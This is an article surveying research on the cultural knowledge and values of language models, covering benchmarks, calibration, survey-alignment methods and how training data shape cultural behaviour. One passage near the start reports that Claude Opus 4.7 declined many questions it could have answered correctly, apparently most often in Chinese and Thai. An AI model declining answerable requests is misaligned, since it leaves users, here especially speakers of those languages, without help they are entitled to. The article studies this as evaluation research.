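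Someone arranging a funeral would probably prefer "I don't know" to an answer with a one in four chance of being right. If each wrong answer cancelled out a right one, Claude Opus 4.7 would come second with 17.8, behind Gemini with 38.3 and ahead of Opus 4.6 with 14.0 and GPT-5.5 with 11.9.

Cultural competence includes recognising the limits of one's knowledge, so declining a question is a sign of competence if the model would otherwise get it wrong. Comparing the two Claude models gives a rough check of this. Opus 4.7 declined 38.8 per cent of the questions and Opus 4.6 declined 17.8 per cent. The newer model's share of wrong answers was 12.4 percentage points lower, and its share of right answers was 8.6 points lower. If its extra refusals had been picked at random from the questions that Opus 4.6 answered, the share of wrong answers would have fallen by about 8.7 points and the share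 of right answers by about 12.3. Assuming that the two models know about the same amount, Opus 4.7 was partly able to identify the questions it would get wrong, but it also declined many that it could have answered correctly.

Opus 4.7 may also have declined to answer much more often in some languages than in others. Its F-score was 68.9 in French and 61.3 in Indonesian, but 11.3 in Chinese and 16.9 in Thai, where Opus 4.6 had scored 43.9 and 51.0. The newer model is unlikely to have lost so much knowledge of two cultures, so it probably declined far more often in those languages. Chen and colleagues do not break refusals down by language, so this remains a guess. If it is correct, the model is honest with people who use it in Chinese or Thai but often fails to help them.

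### Confidence in wrong answers

A model that answers when it is unsure could still warn the user. Chen and colleagues therefore asked models to state their confidence in each answer on a scale from 0 to 100, and calculated the expected calibration error. They sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the percentage of its answers that were correct. The error is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more:

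ECE = Σ (nₖ / n) × |accₖ − confₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in group k, n is the total number of answers, accₖ is the percentage correct in the group and confₖ is its average confidence. If a model's confidence is 95 per cent for every answer but only 40 per cent of the answers are right, its error is 55.

GPT-5.2 had the lowest reported calibration error, at 34.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on knowledge but had an error of 39.1, and Qwen3-Next had 68.2. Most models were right only 20 to 50 per cent of the time when they reported more than 90 per cent confidence. Chen and colleagues call GPT-5.2's calibration reasonable, but that seems too favourable for an error of about a third of the scale.

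The problem is probably smaller in ordinary use. The researchers had removed questions that were easy for models, which leaves more room for overconfidence. They also told each model in the prompt that it was an expert "with encyclopedic knowledge", although they asked it to recognise its blind spots.

### Web search, repeated attempts and translation

Chen and colleagues also tried to improve the answers without retraining the models. Supplying web search results with each question raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and Doubao 2.0 Lite by 4 to 5 points, but DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 18.5 per cent. In a separate comparison, the score was 21.1 for questions in their original language, 25.5 after translation into English, 25.9 with web search in the original language, and 25.8 with both. These scores are not comparable with the main results, where DeepSeek V3.2 got 39.0 per cent right, but the changes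 suggest that translation and search each help a little and that combining them brings no further gain.

One reason may be that much of the information is not available in English. The researchers found direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions. They used only one search system, and a system with better coverage of local archives and forums might have helped more.

The researchers put each question to a model up to 32 times. With more attempts, the model was more likely to give at least one right answer, but also at least one wrong one. A user who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which is right. The occasional successes suggest that a model retains some knowledge it can't reliably recall, though some of them must be lucky guesses. Elicitation tries to reach this partial knowledge.

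### Everyday habits and etiquette

BLEnD and NormAd are older tests, and several of the training experiments described later rely on them. They test knowledge that is closer to daily life than how many times a gong sounds at a Murut Kolor burial.

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) covers everyday knowledge in 16 countries and regions and 13 languages. Local people wrote questions about food, sport, work, family, education and holidays, such as what time people in a region usually have dinner. Other locals answered them from their own experience, without search engines. A model either gives a short answer or chooses from four options, each reflecting a different country or region.

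Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, extended the BLEnD test to more than 30 pairs of language and culture, and organised a competition. They reported results mainly for the new pairs because some models may have trained on the original questions, a risk for any study that uses BLEnD to measure improvement. On the short-answer questions, OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, given only simple instructions, averaged 59.5 per cent, the same as the winning team. GPT-4.1's scores ranged from 85.2 per cent for Singapore in English to 31.2 per cent for Morocco in Arabic. For Ireland, it got 60 per cent right in English and 41 per cent in Irish, so a model does not always show more local knowledge in the local language. The marking program standardised spelling and word endings and then looked for exact matches, so it probably rejected some correct answers that used unexpected words.

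*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can judge if somebody's behaviour was acceptable. It contains about 2,600 short descriptions of social situations from 75 countries. In some versions the model gets only the name of the country, and in others it gets a general value that applies there. The models in the original study struggled with both. All the descriptions are in English, so the scores don't measure how well a model handles the same situations in Thai or Arabic.

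### Using knowledge when nobody asks for it

NormAd prompts the model to judge somebody's manners, but real users often don't realise that there is anything to judge. In *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 20 customs or laws that outsiders could easily break in each of ten countries. For each one, they wrote a short message from someone about to break it and five longer requests in which the same mistake was a minor detail. For instance, a user asking for help with a larger task mentions a plan to throw bread away, which is disrespectful in Türkiye.

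On average, ten leading models pointed out the problem in 83.2 per cent of the short messages but only 49.9 per cent of the longer requests, and all ten did worse on the longer ones. In about a third of the cases, then, the models probably had the knowledge but failed to use it, which a test of facts would not have shown.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on the longer requests, at 76.1 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 72.7. Grok 4.20 scored 25.4 per cent and Llama 4 Maverick 11.5. The ten models averaged 69.5 per cent for the United States, 38.5 for Türkiye and 37.7 for India. Because the researchers used one language per country, they could not tell whether the models were weaker on the culture or on the language.

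Choi and colleagues also tested 27 regional models, built or adapted for a particular country or region. Most scored below 15 per cent, and several scored zero. Many were small, but some large ones also did badly, so training on local text does not guarantee that a model will detect a local problem.

These rates may understate how well some models would serve a user, because a model is scored as correct only if its reply explicitly recognises the problem. A reply that suggested turning the old bread into a pudding, without mentioning the custom, would count as a failure even though it would prevent the offence.

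### One right answer per country

Nearly all these tests assume that people in a country agree. *Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, 2026) examined 515 questions about everyday life in five regions of India. People in the east agreed sufficiently on only 276. On 132 questions, most people within each region gave the same answer, but that answer was the same across all five regions for only 52. On the other 80, a test with one correct answer for India would be wrong about at least one region.

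Tests like BLEnD settle differences among local respondents by vote. In BLEnD's multiple-choice questions, the correct option is the one most of them gave, and each newly added place usually had about five respondents. A model can therefore get full marks with answers that are wrong for everyone in the minority.

*Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) shows how such scores can mislead. The study used cultural consensus theory, which infers a group's shared answers from the pattern of agreement among its members and rates each person's "competence" by how closely they match those answers. In some areas of life, models scored higher than members of the culture. The study notes that these models were closer to the majority view but did not necessarily know the culture better than people who live in it.

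### When a model marks the answers

Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers on MSQA and also got the highest score, which raises the suspicion that it favoured its own answers. Chen and colleagues had people check 600 of its grading decisions in nine languages, and they agreed with 98 per cent of them. Agreement was 98 per cent for Gemini's own answers, 98.5 per cent for GPT-5.4's and 97.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6's. Grading errors this rare cannot explain Gemini's 13-point lead, although the check did not include English or Chinese.

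The marking was fairly easy, because Gemini only had to check whether a reply contained the listed answer. Open-ended answers are harder to mark. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), a study of knowledge about the Igbo people of Nigeria, found that Gemini 2.0 rated the accuracy and depth of answers significantly higher than native experts did. A model that knows little about Igbo culture can easily rate a detailed but invented answer as accurate.

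Researchers who want to test explanations and advice, which are closer to competence than isolated facts are, therefore need people who know the culture. For IndQA, 261 experts in India wrote the questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria for marking each reply, as OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* describes. With these, marking depends much less on the judge's own knowledge, though a good answer that the experts did not think of may still lose marks.

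## Comparing models' answers with opinion surveys

Questions such as how important religion is in life, or whether divorce can be justified, have no correct answer, so researchers compare a model's answers with those that people in different countries gave in opinion surveys. Most use the World Values Survey, an international research project that began in 1981 and repeats its questions in waves of about five years. The seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, covered 66 countries.

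### How the comparison works

Researchers first choose questions that a model can sensibly answer. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) left out questions about people's own health and about local political parties, and kept 101. Next, researchers give the model each question with its answer options and work out the share of its answers that each option gets. They can ask the question many times and count the replies, read off the probability that the model gives each option, or ask the model to state the percentages. Finally, they measure how far these shares are from those of each country's respondents, and average the distance over all the questions.

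Here is an invented example with one question, "How important is religion in your life?", and two countries.

| | Very | Rather | Not very | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Country B | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Model | 20% | 30% | 35% | 15% |

When the options have an order, a common measure is the normalised Wasserstein distance. It is the average number of steps that answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other, divided by the largest possible number of steps:

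D = Σ |Fᵢ − Gᵢ| / (k − 1)

k is the number of options, and Fᵢ and Gᵢ are the shares of answers up to and including option i in the two distributions. For Country A, D is (0.40 + 0.35 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.28. For Country B, it is (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.15) / 3 = 0.15, so the model's answers are closer to Country B's. A model that always gave the same answer could not match either country exactly. For Country A, the best single answer is "very", which gives a distance of 0.20.

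The meaning of the distance between a model's answers and the survey results depends on the prompt. If the prompt contains only the question, the answers show the model's default position, and the distance measures cultural alignment in the usual sense. If the prompt asks how people in Jordan would answer, the model has to make a prediction, and the exercise is closer to a knowledge test in which the survey percentages are the correct answers. Many studies call both alignment.

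### The first results

Durmus and colleagues (2023) put questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, to a language model. When asked in English with no country named, the model gave answers most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and several European and South American countries. Naming a country could bring the answers closer to that country's, but the model sometimes justified them with stereotypes. Asking in Russian, Turkish or Chinese did not reliably bring the answers closer to those of people who speak these languages. Atari and colleagues (2023) gave models psychological tests and found that the models' results were unusual by worldwide standards and most resembled those of people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

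Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on a well-known map of the world's cultures. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on survival and security to an emphasis on self-expression, which includes tolerance and political participation. A country's or model's position depends on answers to ten survey questions. When the prompt described the model as an average human being, all five models were near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

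Tao and colleagues then told the model that it was an average person born and living in a particular country. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), this improved the match for 71 to 81 per cent of countries in the later GPT versions. The result was encouraging because naming a country takes almost no effort, unlike fine-tuning a model on survey data. But for the other 19 to 29 per cent of countries, it made no difference or made the match worse.

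The Western lean has since appeared in other companies' models. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the ten questions with twelve models, including four from China. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map, and the other ten all fell in the half that favours self-expression. This is a loose test, though, because half the map is a large area, and most of the twelve models were small or old.

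### Naming a country or using its language

A user in Cairo is more likely to write in Arabic than to say they are Egyptian, so it matters whether language alone is enough for a model's answers to match those of local people. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) tested ten models with 63 survey questions in 11 languages, each paired with one country. Some prompts asked the model to answer from the perspective of a human, and others from the perspective of someone from a named culture, such as a Dutch person. Naming the culture improved the match with real respondents more than using the local language did. Doing both was no better than naming the culture in English. Whatever the prompt, Chinese, European and American models still leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

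The 2025 preprint of *LLMs and Cultural Values* shows that naming a country can produce a caricature. When the researchers asked for a Dutch person's ideal job, Gemini 1.5 Pro described leading bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. Llama 3.1 70B, answering as a Russian, began several replies with "Comrade". These replies may still have contained a reasonable number on the survey scale, and the distance measure uses only that number.

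These models date from 2024 or earlier. Wedgwood and colleagues tested newer ones on 13 combinations of language and country. They first prompted each model in English, without naming a country, and measured how far its answers were from those of real respondents. The table shows how much closer the answers came with four other prompts, all in the local language. A negative number means they moved further away.

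| Model | Language only | "The user is from this country" | "Answer as a person from this country" | "Predict how a person from this country would answer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The language alone did little or made things worse, as in the older models. Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models, but the gains look modest against starting distances of 0.31 to 0.37. For GPT-5.4, the distance fell by about a fifth. The true improvement is probably larger, because the researchers recorded only one answer per question in each setting, and a single answer can't match a divided population. Gemini's result is less certain than GPT-5.4's because Gemini gave a usable prediction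 for only 79 per cent of the questions.

The models improved most on religion, gender roles and work, and least on democracy and trust in institutions. Jordan, Egypt, India and China were among the countries with the largest gains. Respondents in these countries differ clearly from the models' default answers on subjects like religion. Most Jordanians, for example, are more religious than those answers imply, so a model could improve a good deal on Jordan just by making its answers more religious.

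Still newer models appear to predict countries' survey answers quite well. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash to estimate the percentage of people in each of 40 countries who would choose each answer. On the cultural map, the models generally put countries close to their most recent surveyed positions, though several years behind. The study tested prediction, so it does not show that the models' own default answers have become less Western.

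The language of a prompt can also override what a user has said about themselves. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) give the example of a British user who gets Shakespeare as an answer in English but Cervantes in Spanish. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that the position a model treats as neutral on political topics changed with the language of the prompt, but a gap between two languages on one topic could shrink or reverse on another.

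### Language skill and consistency

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether models that handle a language better also reflect its speakers' values better, using English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They asked models to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic, without naming a country. Another model then sorted the imagined replies into for, against and neither. The score was the share in favour, leaving out the "neither" replies, so seven for, one against and two neither would give 7/8, or 0.875. The researchers correlated these scores with the shares of real respondents in favour.

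In a preprint, Rystrøm and colleagues compared Google's Gemma models, which differ mainly in size, with OpenAI's successive releases from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. Greater language skill was associated with closer cultural alignment in all four languages for the Gemma models, but OpenAI's models showed no consistent relationship. Self-consistency, or how closely a model's answers agree when it is asked about the same topic again, predicted alignment more strongly than language skill did.

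Random variation weakens correlations, which explains some of the link with self-consistency. A more consistent model will tend to match real populations better even if it has no better information about them. Human answers were also more consistent than the models'. Correlations between repeated samples of a country's respondents ranged from 0.66 to 0.84, generally higher than the models' self-consistency scores.

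The published version added a third family, OLMo, and used a different model to sort the replies, among other changes. The overall conclusion stayed the same, but several results reversed. In Dutch, five of the six models in the preprint matched American values better than local ones, but none of the nine in the published version did. In Portuguese, the count rose from none of the six to all nine. For OpenAI's models in English, the relationship between language skill and alignment changed from positive to negative. The finding that language skill doesn't guarantee alignment is therefore much more reliable than any claim about a particular language.

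### Do the answers depend on the form of the question?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that survey comparisons in general suffer from this kind of instability. They gave five leading models of the time 180 questions and changed only the format. The options ran either from most to least or from least to most, and the model replied with either a number or the text of the option. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher could therefore conclude that a model was closer to one country or another depending on how they laid out the options.

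Khan and colleagues also show that leaving out a neutral option can create an apparent preference. Mazeika and colleagues had earlier made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries, and concluded that it valued lives differently depending on nationality. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

Naming a country in the prompt did not solve the problem. On average, the models' answers were about six times as far from those of real populations as the populations were from one another, and still nearly twice as far after researchers optimised the prompt. These ratios probably exaggerate the failure, because a country's figures summarise many people, while a model that picks one option per question is more like a single respondent. Most individuals are also further from their national average than national averages are from one another.

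Nguyen and Ahmad measured instability for each model and question with a noise-to-signal ratio:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

The terms in the numerator are the standard deviations of a model's answers when the researchers repeated the prompt and when they reworded it. The denominator is the standard deviation between the models' average answers. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, which means that the noise was larger than the differences between models. Changing only the tone of the prompt moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on the cultural map, which is comparable to the distance between some countries.

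However, the ratio also rises when models agree with one another, because agreement shrinks the denominator. A high ratio means that researchers often can't tell models apart, but the models could still all lean the same way. Defenders of the method can point out that models keep landing on the same side of the map, whereas random noise would scatter them across it. But some of this shared lean could come from the way researchers word their prompts, since Nguyen and Ahmad found that both a friendly and a combative tone tended to push models further towards secular and self-expressive values.

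Another reply is that better methods produce steadier answers. In the preprint of *LLMs and Cultural Values*, models gave their most common answer 87 per cent of the time when the wording stayed the same, so averaging over many wordings should remove much of the noise. Asking for percentages also seems to help. Daryani and colleagues cite a study in which models' estimates for different wordings of a prompt correlated at above 0.96. But this is evidence that models have stable beliefs about what people in a country think, not that they have stable values of their own.

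*The Culture Within* (2026) compared how similarly models represent pairs of countries internally with how similarly people in those countries answered the World Values Survey. Across 903 pairs, the correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.54, while geographical distance alone gave 0.25. Models therefore contain some information about cultural differences, even if their answers express it unreliably.

Human surveys also have problems with wording. The preprint of *LLMs and Cultural Values* notes that the official German version of a question about casual sex refers to frequently changing partners, while the Arabic version refers to sex outside marriage. Khan and colleagues did not test how much their format changes would change people's answers, so their experiment doesn't show that models are less stable than people. They also say that survey evaluations are not fundamentally invalid. The evidence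 supports using surveys to detect a broad lean across many models and prompts, but not to make precise claims that one model is closest to one country's values.

### When names and wording pass for culture

Researchers can also look for cultural differences in what models write. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) audited 89,253 outputs from 12 models in English, French and Chinese. Many were short stories and news items about people in 18 occupations. A program picked out cultural details, such as croissants, the Moon Festival or a character called Grandma Li, and rated how relevant each was to the cultures associated with the three languages. On average, the details were most relevant to the culture associated with the text's language, which looks like good evidence that models adapt to a culture.

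Feng and colleagues then checked how much of this was due to names and wording. They trained a second program to guess which language each detail came from. It was right 99 per cent of the time with the original words, which themselves reveal the language. After translation into English, its accuracy fell to 72 per cent. When the researchers also replaced names with a neutral marker, it fell to 56 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing.

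A model can thus make a story look French by calling the baker Monsieur Léon, without changing how the characters live. The test is somewhat harsh, because it also removes names that carry real cultural content, such as those of universities and cities. The program found a cultural detail in only 6.6 per cent of the stories and news items, which is perhaps more telling. It may have missed some, though, since nobody checked the texts for details it had overlooked.

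### Is a national average the right target?

Even if survey scores were perfectly reliable, a model should not necessarily match them. Rystrøm and colleagues note that about 8 per cent of Danes oppose abortion, compared with close to 40 per cent of Americans. A model that reproduced the American distribution would oppose abortion in about four out of ten conversations, regardless of who asked. If it matched only the average, it would take a middle position that many Americans on both sides reject.

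An average can also favor a model that barely distinguishes between countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for all countries clustered near the middle of nearly every scale. Such a model will seem well aligned with any country whose own answers are near the middle.

This target is riskiest for people who disagree with the majority. In a country where most respondents consider homosexuality unjustifiable, a more closely aligned model could give a gay user worse advice. The regional differences in everyday life in India, described earlier, suggest that a national figure may also be wrong for whole regions. A model that infers a user's values from their nationality makes the same mistake as the nurse who assumed they knew how Hispanic patients respond to pain.

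Opinions within a country also change over time. Daryani and colleagues followed 40 countries through surveys from about 1999 to 2023 and classed only four as stable. The four models they tested captured just part of the change and rarely reproduced cases where a country had reversed direction. A model trained to match the latest survey would be fitted to opinions already several years old.

The best argument for using national figures as a target is that a model without one still has default answers, which in these tests are closer to Dutch or American opinion than to Egyptian or Indian. Comparing models with surveys can reveal this to developers who might otherwise assume their model is neutral. But reducing an unintended lean is a more limited aim than giving each country a model whose answers match its average opinion. Someone planning a health campaign in Jordan needs an accurate prediction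 of what Jordanians think. A Jordanian deciding whether to divorce may want to know how relatives are likely to react, but has not asked the model to agree with them. Both need a model that can describe the range of opinion in the country and how much people disagree.

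## Tracing a model's cultural behaviour to its data

Models tend to do badly on questions about places that their training text rarely covers, such as Nigeria, but this does not prove that missing text causes the wrong answers. A country with little text online may also have languages that the software handles badly. The test questions about it may come from more obscure sources, and the people who rate a model's answers may include no one from there. If these were the causes, adding Nigerian text would help less than a developer hoped.

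To get closer to the cause of a model's cultural behaviour, researchers can search the training text for the things the model writes, compare the model before and after a stage of training, or change the data and train again. Retraining is the most convincing method because only the data differ, but it is also the most expensive.

### Searching the training text

OLMo-7B is one of the few models whose pretraining text, Dolma, anyone can search. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) used the model in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* to develop MEMOed, a method for deciding whether a model has memorised a link between a culture and an item. They gave OLMo-7B unfinished lines about food and clothing, such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, he probably likes to eat". They collected 300 endings for each of 110 cultures, and another model extracted 2,370 different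 foods and 1,002 garments from them.

The researchers then looked for documents from which the model could have learned each link. A document counts if it mentions the culture and the item within 2,048 tokens of each other, the most text the model processes at once in training, and names that culture at least as often as all other cultures combined. If it names the culture less often, but at least half as often as the others combined, it counts only when the culture and the item are within two sentences of each other.

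The contribution score, s, is the number of these documents divided by the number of all documents that contain the item. Li and colleagues calculated it for every culture for which the model had named the item, and then measured how far each culture stood out:

z = (s − mean of the scores) / standard deviation of the scores

They treated an item as memorised for a culture if z was at least 2.6. Biryani met this threshold for India, but roast turkey did not meet it for any culture. When the model had named an item for five cultures or fewer, they chose the culture with the highest score, provided that score was above 1/110.

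This cut-off works badly for things that several cultures share. Among n cultures, z cannot exceed √(n − 1), so an item that the model names for only six or seven cultures cannot reach the cut-off of 2.6. Two cultures with equally strong links to a dish can both pass only if the model names it for at least 16 cultures. This may be partly why biryani counted as memorised for India but not Pakistan, and the hijab for Iran but not Saudi Arabia. Li and colleagues class the Pakistani biryani and the Saudi hijab as cases where the model carried an item over from another culture, although both are good answers.

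By this measure, the model had memorised 46 per cent of the foods and 26 per cent of the garments for at least one culture. Cultures that appeared in more documents had more memorised items, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. The model had memorised at least one food for 97 of the 110 cultures, but at least one garment for only 45.

However, memorised items rarely appeared in the answers. On average they made up 4 per cent of food responses and less than 1 per cent of clothing responses. The share for food ranged from 42 per cent for Mexico to zero for Trinidad. Most answers named things like chicken, rice, jeans or a shirt. Only 98 foods and 110 garments appeared for at least half of the cultures, but they made up 79 per cent of food responses and 91 per cent of clothing responses.

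The likely reason is how often these words appear in general. After "is probably wearing", "a shirt" is a common continuation whoever the neighbour is, so the word "Japanese" has to make "a yukata" much more likely before it can match "a shirt". Nearly all the common garments appeared in Dolma at least 1,000 times as often, on average, as the memorised ones. The larger this ratio was, the more cultures the model named the item for.

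These answers are bland rather than wrong, since a Japanese neighbour may well wear a shirt. But they suggest that adding a modest amount of new text would have a limited effect. A few thousand documents about Trinidadian dress might let the model memorise a link between Trinidad and particular clothes, but "shirt" would still be far more common in the training data.

Li and colleagues got consistent results from a later version of OLMo-7B, but they did not test other model families or retrain the model without the documents. Their evidence therefore shows which links the model could have learned from the text and that its answers closely follow frequencies in the text, but it does not prove that particular documents produced particular answers.

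### When a name is also an ordinary word

A shortage of text can't explain everything, because models working in Arabic also have trouble with Arab names that appear very often. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) expanded the CAMeL benchmark to 58,086 names of people, places, foods and other things associated with Arab or Western culture. They asked models to pick out one of these names from a text, in Arabic and in English translation. Both versions mean the same, so a gap between Arab and Western names that appears only in Arabic probably comes from how the model handles the language rather than from ignorance of Arab culture.

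In Arabic, Llama 3.3 70B correctly picked out 80.7 per cent of Arab place names and 95.6 per cent of Western ones. In English, the figures were 98.6 and 99.9 per cent. For women's names, a 14-point gap in Arabic disappeared in English. But in Arabic the model did slightly better on Arab drinks than on Western ones.

The models' training data are not public, so Naous and Xu then counted how often each Arab name occurred in mC4, a public collection of web text. Models did best on names that occurred roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times. As expected, they did worse on some of the rarest names, but they also did worse on names that occurred more than a million times. The drop for these very common names was much steeper in Arabic than in English.

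Many of the most frequent names are also ordinary Arabic words. The dish name makloube also means "flipped", whereas "lasagna" written in Arabic letters means only lasagna. Arabic has no capital letters to show which meaning the writer intends. Even models with about 70 billion parameters barely reached 70 per cent on frequent Arab place names that are also ordinary words, while most models reached nearly 90 per cent on other frequent Arab place names. Words from other languages written in Arabic script add to the confusion. For example, the name of the Moroccan town Ouazzane is spelled the same as a Farsi word for "weight".

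Splitting text into tokens seems to make this worse. The usual methods merge sequences of letters that often occur together, so a very common word becomes a single token, while a rare one stays in several pieces. If makloube is one token, the model starts from the same internal representation whether the text is about lunch or a flipped car, and has to work out the meaning from the surrounding words. Models did worst on Arab place names that were a single token, especially those with another meaning, and did better on names split into more tokens.

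Giving a model a larger Arabic vocabulary, which turns more words into single tokens, can therefore do harm. The models with medium-sized Arabic vocabularies did best, and the problem was most obvious in ARBERT, a model trained only on Arabic whose vocabulary has 93,000 Arabic tokens. The models also differ in other ways, so the best size is uncertain. A vocabulary can also be too small. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (Pundalik, Sawarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Llama tokeniser splits the average Malayalam word into 16 pieces, compared with 1.35 for an English word.

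Naous and Xu count every use of a word, so a million appearances of "flipped" may include very little about the dish makloube. Their results therefore don't mean that models have seen too much about Arab culture. More text about the dish might help, but more Arabic text in general would not help much. Larger models already do better.

Picking out a name in a sentence is also a different skill from knowing about what it refers to. A model could know more about makloube in Arabic than in English and still miss the word more often in Arabic sentences. Knowing more in Arabic would fit the better access to local knowledge that *The Masked Advantage* reports.

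### Changing the mixture of languages

In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models trained on more Arabic answer more like Egyptians. They selected 303 Egyptians from the World Values Survey and matched each with an American of the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status. They described each person to a model, including where they lived, and asked it to answer 30 survey questions as that person. The model got full marks for the person's actual answer and, where the options had an order, partial marks for a nearby one. The researchers left out questions that both members of a pair had answered the same way.

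GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat were trained mainly on English, and mT0-XXL on a more even mix of languages. AceGPT was Llama 2 with further training on Arabic and English. All four models matched the Americans better than the Egyptians.

Llama 2 and AceGPT make the most useful comparison because they share a base. When the questions were in Arabic, AceGPT scored 49.5 at imitating Egyptians, against 44.7 for Llama 2. When they were in English, it scored 54.6 at imitating Americans, against 63.9. Averaged over both languages, AceGPT's extra training raised the Egyptian score by 1.5 points and lowered the American one by 10.3. The gap between the two countries shrank from 16.8 points to 5.0, mostly because the model got worse at imitating Americans.

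AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that AceGPT lost some of its knowledge of American culture. It may also have become less consistent, which would make its answers match those of any population less closely. When the researchers reworded a question in English, AceGPT gave the same answer less often than Llama 2. AceGPT scored 62 out of 100 for consistency, and Llama 2 scored 79.

An even mixture of languages did not guarantee a better match either. In Arabic, mT0-XXL, which was trained on such a mixture, scored 46.7 for its match with the Egyptians, below GPT-3.5's 50.2. But GPT-3.5 is a much larger model, so the comparison is weak evidence about the mixture's effect.

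The same study shows that a model's answers can change without any change to its data. The researchers wrote an "anthropological prompt" that asks the model to consider seven things before it answers:

- how insiders and outsiders see the question
- the person's cultural context, including language, home and family ties
- personal values and experience
- income and class
- the principle that no culture is better than another
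- age and place
- the exact wording of the question

The model then writes a paragraph of reasoning and picks an answer. With this prompt in English, GPT-3.5's score on the Egyptians rose from 48.3 to 51.0, and its scores for different social classes and levels of education became more equal. The 2.7-point gain is close to the 3.1 points gained by asking GPT-3.5 in Arabic. Some of the shortfall therefore came from how the model was prompted rather than from missing data. AlKhamissi and colleagues tried the prompt only on GPT-3.5, and they did not test whether a request to reason first, without the anthropology, would have worked as well.

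Controlled experiments that train the same model on different data mixtures are rare. *Marco-MoE* (2026), a report on a family of open multilingual models, describes one attempt. The developers added artificially generated multiple-choice questions about regional culture to the last phase of pretraining, where they made up 9.8 per cent of the data. This consistently raised scores on tasks that need local knowledge. The result is better evidence that training data affects cultural performance than a comparison of unrelated models would be. But practice with multiple-choice questions may also teach a model how to answer them, so a multiple-choice test could exaggerate what the model learned about the regions.

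### What post-training adds

Post-training, as well as pretraining text, can shape a model's cultural outlook. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B from before and after post-training. They measured how closely each version's answers to 245 opinion poll questions matched those given by people in each of seven countries: the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia.

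The table shows, in percentage points, how much more closely Llama 2 matched Americans than it matched people in three other countries. A negative number means it matched people in the other country more closely.

| Compared with | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other models changed in a similar way, and all of them went from matching Nigerians better to matching Americans better. How well they matched Americans relative to Germans or Australians hardly changed. These shifts are small, but they mean at least part of the lean towards American opinion arises after pretraining.

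In Ryan and colleagues' test of English dialects, supervised fine-tuning seemed to matter more than preference tuning. The models read conversations from a game in which one player gives clues and the other guesses a word, and had to name the word themselves. Before post-training, they did about equally badly with American, Indian and Nigerian speakers. One round of fine-tuning raised Mistral's accuracy by 29 points for American speakers, 20 for Nigerian and 15 for Indian, which opened a gap between the groups. Preference tuning changed the results much less. Ryan and colleagues could not separate the two stages for Llama 2 Chat, because Meta never released the version that had gone through fine-tuning but not preference tuning.

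Even accidental content in the fine-tuning data seems to have had an effect. Tülu 2's developers meant its data to be in English, but 13 per cent was in other languages, mostly from conversations shared online. The model's reading comprehension improved in all nine languages tested. The data contained only 71 examples in Bengali, however, and on a separate task of finding answers in a passage, the preference-tuned version did 8.2 per cent worse in Bengali than its base model, Llama 2.

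### Who rates the answers

The people who rate answers for preference tuning could also pass on their culture, but developers say little about them. OpenAI reported that the raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. Ryan and colleagues note that the makers of most human-written preference datasets since then have not published such details. For three of the four chat models in their study, GPT-4 rated the answers instead of people. The cultural origin of those ratings is even harder to trace, because it depends on how OpenAI trained GPT-4.

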